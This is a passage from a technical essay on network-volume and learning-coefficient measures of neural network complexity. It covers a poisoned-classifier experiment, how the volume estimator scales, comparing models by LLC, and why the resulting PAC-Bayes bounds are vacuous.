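Before running their experiments, Scherlis and Belrose predicted that networks which generalise well would have larger volumes than equally well-fitted networks which do not. To create a network that generalises poorly, they trained a ConvNeXt image classifier to fit CIFAR-10 while also rewarding it for mistakes on a separate "poison" set. This network had a smaller volume than a normally trained one. The difference appeared on test images outside the poison set, and on training images that both networks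 classified well. This suggests that the measure could reveal hidden complexity in a network whose ordinary behaviour looks normal.

The comparison is an easy one, though, because the poisoned network had to learn additional behaviour. For much of training it had the larger volume because it had learned less, and its loss was worse on the training, test and poison sets. Its volume fell below the normal network's only after about 30,000 steps, when it began to overfit. Volume can therefore be a sign of good generalisation only among networks that fit the training data about equally well.

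Scherlis and Belrose also varied the cutoff of 0.01 nats. Over a wide range, the estimated volume grew as the cutoff to the power N/2, as it would for a regular model. LLC estimates are much lower than N/2. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the difference comes from using the KL divergence or from the Gaussian prior, but their estimator may be the cause. Suppose half of a network's directions have no effect and the prior limits them. The true volume then grows as the cutoff to the power N/4. But almost every random direction is an even mixture of directions that have an effect and directions that don't, so the distance r to the boundary grows as the square root of the cutoff. The estimated volume scales as r^N, so its exponent is again N/2. If the estimator is the cause, we can't tell from the measured exponent whether the network is singular.

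### Choosing between two networks

In ResNet18, lower LLCs were associated with better test accuracy. In the Pythia models, later checkpoints had higher LLCs even though they predicted text better. Both can happen because free energy depends on fit as well as complexity. Ranking models by LLC alone is therefore reasonable only when their losses are equal, which is not the case in most practical choices between models.

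Even for networks with equal loss, the evidence comes mainly from one architecture and one data set, with one setting varied at a time. Comparing different architectures is harder because they may need different sampling parameters. Learning capacity avoids that problem, but it did not reliably predict test loss either.

### Turning a measure into a guarantee

Even a strong correlation does not bound the error of the next network. Wang and Yang's guarantee for Gibbs posteriors requires the true λ or an upper bound on it. A sampled estimate is neither, and if it is too low, the resulting guarantee may be false.

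Local volume can enter a PAC-Bayes bound more directly. If the prior is the initialisation distribution and the posterior is the same distribution restricted to the region around the trained weights, the KL divergence between them is exactly minus the logarithm of the local volume. The volume has to be estimated, and an overestimate would make the bound too low, but large overestimates are unlikely. The estimate's average over repeated samples equals the true volume, so it can exceed 20 times the true volume at most 5% of the time. Allowing for an overestimate of up to that factor adds only log 20, or about 3 nats, to the KL divergence.

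But the resulting bound is vacuous. For ConvNeXt, the base-ten logarithm of the probability is in the negative millions. Even a probability of one in 10^1,000,000 gives a KL divergence of 2.3 million nats, which adds 92 to the linear bound with t = ½ and 50,000 training images. The divergence would have to be below 25,000 nats to add less than 1. Lotfi and colleagues' bounds with a fixed prior show that much shorter descriptions exist, at least for networks trained to be compressible.
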